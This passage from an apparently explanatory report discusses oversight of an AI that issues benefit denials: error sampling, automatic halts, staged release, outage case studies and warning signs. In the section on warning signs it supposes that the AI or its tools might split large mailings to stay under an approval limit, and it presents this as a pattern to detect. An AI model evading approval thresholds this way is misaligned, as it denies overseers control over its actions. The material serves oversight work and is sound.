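The agency therefore needs 299 files, which take about 50 hours at ten minutes each. The sample grows quickly as errors become rarer:

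| Share of decisions that are wrong | Files needed for a 95% chance of seeing an error |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers hold only if reviewers recognise every error in the files they check. If they notice only half the errors, they need to check 598 files at a 1% error rate.

A purely random sample is also a slow way to find a fault in a small group. Suppose that 2% of denials involve a certain payslip format, and the AI gets one in five of those wrong. These errors make up 0.4% of all denials, so the agency would need 748 random files for a 95% chance of seeing one, but only 14 if reviewers drew files from that format alone. Part of every sample should therefore come from each format and data source, starting with the newest.

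At the usual 1% error rate, a sample of 299 files contains about three errors, so a single error isn't a good reason to stop the AI. The agency could halt it automatically at eight errors, which about one sample in a hundred would reach by chance at the usual rate. If the error rate rose to 5%, about 98% of samples would trigger the halt, but at 2% only about a quarter would. Staff would detect smaller rises only by combining several samples.

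An automatic halt takes away the AI's permission to issue denials, and it takes effect without waiting for a manager to agree. Other signals can trigger it, such as twice the usual number of denials in a morning. The agency has to decide beforehand what continues during a halt. The AI can keep answering questions about opening hours, and it should probably keep issuing approvals unless the suspected fault affects them as well.

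### Releasing a change to 1% of claimants first

Suppose a new fraud threshold wrongly stops payments for 5% of the claimants it applies to. The number of people harmed depends on how far the agency has released it when someone notices:

| Release when the agency stops | Claimants exposed | Payments wrongly stopped | Repair time at 500 a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,000 | 200 | 2 working days |
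| 10% | 40,000 | 2,000 | 4 weeks |
| Everyone | 400,000 | 20,000 | 40 weeks |

Starting with 1% of people exposes 396,000 fewer than starting with everyone. Even if the threshold wrongly stopped all 4,000 payments, staff could just manage to restore them within eight weeks if they noticed the error at once.

The agency has to wait at each stage until harm would be visible. For a fraud threshold, it has to wait for at least one payment date and then allow some time for people to call. Small faults can still get through. If 20 payments in a group of 4,000 normally stop each month, nobody will notice two more, but the same fault would stop 200 payments across all claimants. The first stage can also miss small groups. If 100 claimants share an unusual payslip format, there is a 37% chance that a random 1% of claimants includes none of them.

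### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows and regularly receives new instructions for spotting attacks. On 19 July 2024 one such update made computers around the world crash. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch that had been in the software since February:

1. The definition for one type of instruction listed 21 input values, but the software supplied only 20.
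2. In tests and in four earlier updates, the 21st field contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the software never had to look for the missing value.
3. The July update required a specific value in that field. CrowdStrike's validation program also expected 21 inputs and passed it.
4. On customers' computers, the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to large organisations. Withdrawing the file didn't repair computers that had already crashed, and it took ten days for about 99% of CrowdStrike's installations to come back online.

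CrowdStrike already released its software in stages. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that new versions went to its own staff and then to early adopters, and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. But the company classed the July update as configuration data and sent it out without those stages, relying on the validation program and the success of the earlier updates, none of which had used the faulty field. If the update had gone to 1% of the affected devices first, about 85,000 would have crashed, and the fault would have been obvious almost immediately.

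CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, made the software check for missing values and added tests for every field. It also began releasing this kind of update in stages, starting with a small "canary" group. After each stage it waits and collects data, then widens or reverses the release. Customers can now choose when and where updates arrive.

Until recently, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, tested new software versions carefully but changed settings everywhere at once. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes two outages in late 2025 that each began when a configuration change reached data centres in hundreds of cities within seconds. One of the changes was an automatic update to a system that uses AI models to detect bots. An agency could make the same mistake by testing new model versions carefully but changing a fraud threshold, which is also a setting, for everyone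 at once.

In 2026 Cloudflare extended staged release to most of its internal configuration changes, with automatic reversal if a problem appears. If a system can't read a new configuration, it keeps using the last one that worked. The agency could likewise keep the old threshold in force whenever a new one fails a check. It can't copy Cloudflare's order of release as easily. Cloudflare sends some changes first to customers on its free plan, but no group of claimants can better afford a missed payment. The agency could choose the first 1% of claimants at random and keep paying them while staff check each proposal to stop a payment.

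In November 2026 Microsoft's cloud office services failed for about a day, and the US aviation regulator halted departing flights for more than four hours. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that in both cases existing safeguards did not detect or contain a problem caused by a routine change. Neither failure has a known link to AI.

A successful first stage is evidence only about the process it tested. HMRC ran a pilot with 3,656 enquiries in 2024, in which experienced staff first looked for signs that a claimant was still employed in the UK, and this check removed 12% of the matches. HMRC then had to use temporary staff for the wider release and moved the check to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. It also sent travellers to much of Europe a 14-page letter instead of a six-page one. The data covered five years of travel instead of one, which HMRC noticed only after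 the release had begun. The National Audit Office found that staff had agreed the first two changes at a working level, without a formal risk assessment.

### What Amazon changed after its outages

In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes both the report and Amazon's denial that it had any such requirement. The reported rule is therefore a weak precedent.

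Amazon says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving the tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, much like the benefits agency's outdated help page. Amazon also acknowledged that its systems had let the mistake have a broader impact than it should have.

The evidence is firmer for an earlier and much smaller disruption, in December 2025, to a tool that customers use to track their cloud costs. The Financial Times blamed AI coding tools, according to GeekWire, while Amazon blamed a person who had set up access permissions wrongly. Amazon says it then made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

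NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, adds that Amazon began a 90-day "reset" in 2026 that required two reviews for changes to 335 critical retail systems. This second-hand account doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, because a rule for critical systems can apply whether or not an engineer used AI. The benefits agency has good reason to base approval on the system a change can affect, because a wrong threshold stops the same payments whether an official or an AI calculated it.

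### Signs that the allocation is failing

A large number of actions just below a limit is one sign that larger actions are being split. Suppose messages to more than 500 people need approval, and last month's log shows 40 mailings with 450 to 500 recipients but only three with 501 to 550. The gap suggests that staff, the AI or its email tool is splitting large mailings, so the agency should check which mailings share the same text.

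An approval rate close to 100% is harder to interpret. If 1% of the denials that reach caseworkers are wrong, a perfect approver would approve 99% of them. Caseworkers who approve 99.9% reject only one denial in a thousand when ten are wrong, so they must be missing at least nine of every ten errors. To make this comparison, the agency needs an independent estimate of the error rate, which sampled review can also provide.

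Appeals and calls can reveal a shared fault if the agency sorts them by common cause. At HMRC, complaints about Child Benefit overall didn't rise, but weekly calls from people under enquiry rose from 4% of open enquiries in mid-September to 13% two weeks later. Some of the problems were concentrated in Northern Ireland, where people who flew out from a local airport and came home through Ireland appeared never to have returned.

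Slow detection is itself a failure. In the three weeks after calls reached 13%, HMRC opened almost 14,000 more enquiries. It measured losses prevented but didn't directly measure claimants' experience, and it later couldn't tell auditors the average time it took to restart a payment. For every fault, the benefits agency should record when the first wrong decision took effect, when the AI stopped and when the last person got their money. If detection regularly takes four weeks, the formula lowers the limit from 3,000 denials to 2,000.

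### When to reopen the tiers

The ratings describe a particular model, process and workforce, and the agency should redo them when any of these changes:

| Event | What to check again |
|---|---|
| A new model version | Error rates for every decision, starting with a small release |
| A new prompt, rule or data source | Common causes and the number of people affected |
| Someone removes, moves or shortens a check | Any level that depended on it |
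| A new group of claimants or a longer period of past data | Breadth, and whether earlier tests still apply |
| Fewer staff to reopen claims | Aggregate limits, which fall in proportion |
| An automatic halt or a run of successful appeals | All ratings for that decision |

A supplier can update a model without telling its customers, so the agency may not know that it has a new version. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose software for financial firms that regularly checks the supplier's system to see which version is running. If the version has changed, the software automatically changes the agent's validation status. When an agent fails validation, the software also blocks every agent that depends on its output.

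In their simulation of 17 agents, when one agent failed, the six that relied on it were blocked and the other ten kept running. This shows that the method works as designed, but not that it would prevent harm in a real firm. At the benefits agency, a fault in the agent that reads payslips would also stop the agents that calculate income and draft denials, but the agent that answers general questions could continue.

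### What the limits cost

Every halt makes people wait. If the agency stops all claim decisions for three days, 6,000 claims build up, about 4,500 of them from people who should be paid. If the AI can then work only 10% faster than usual, clearing the backlog takes another 30 working days. Halting only the denials avoids most of this delay, but about 15 wrong approvals a day would continue, or more if the fault also affects approvals. Some of the people wrongly approved will later have to repay money they have spent.

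Staged release delays good changes as well as bad ones. Suppose the agency corrects an error that has caused underpayments, applying the correction to 1% of claimants for four weeks and then to 10% for another four. Anyone underpaid outside those groups waits eight weeks for the right amount. The agency can shorten the stages for a change that can only raise payments, since an error would cost money but wouldn't leave anyone without income. Emergencies, such as fast-spreading fraud, may also justify skipping stages. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare had both built fast release channels to respond to new attacks, but Cloudflare concluded that near-instant release, though often useful, was rarely necessary.

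A cautious cap also costs money, because ineligible claimants keep receiving payments until staff reach their cases. At 100 cases a week, HMRC would need more than four and a half years to work through as many cases as it opened in 2025. About 9,000 of the people in the 2025 group turned out to be ineligible. At the current rate for one child, that many claimants would receive more than £240,000 a week in total. HMRC plans to raise the cap as results come in, and in the meantime claimants have a month to prove that they are eligible before it suspends their payments.
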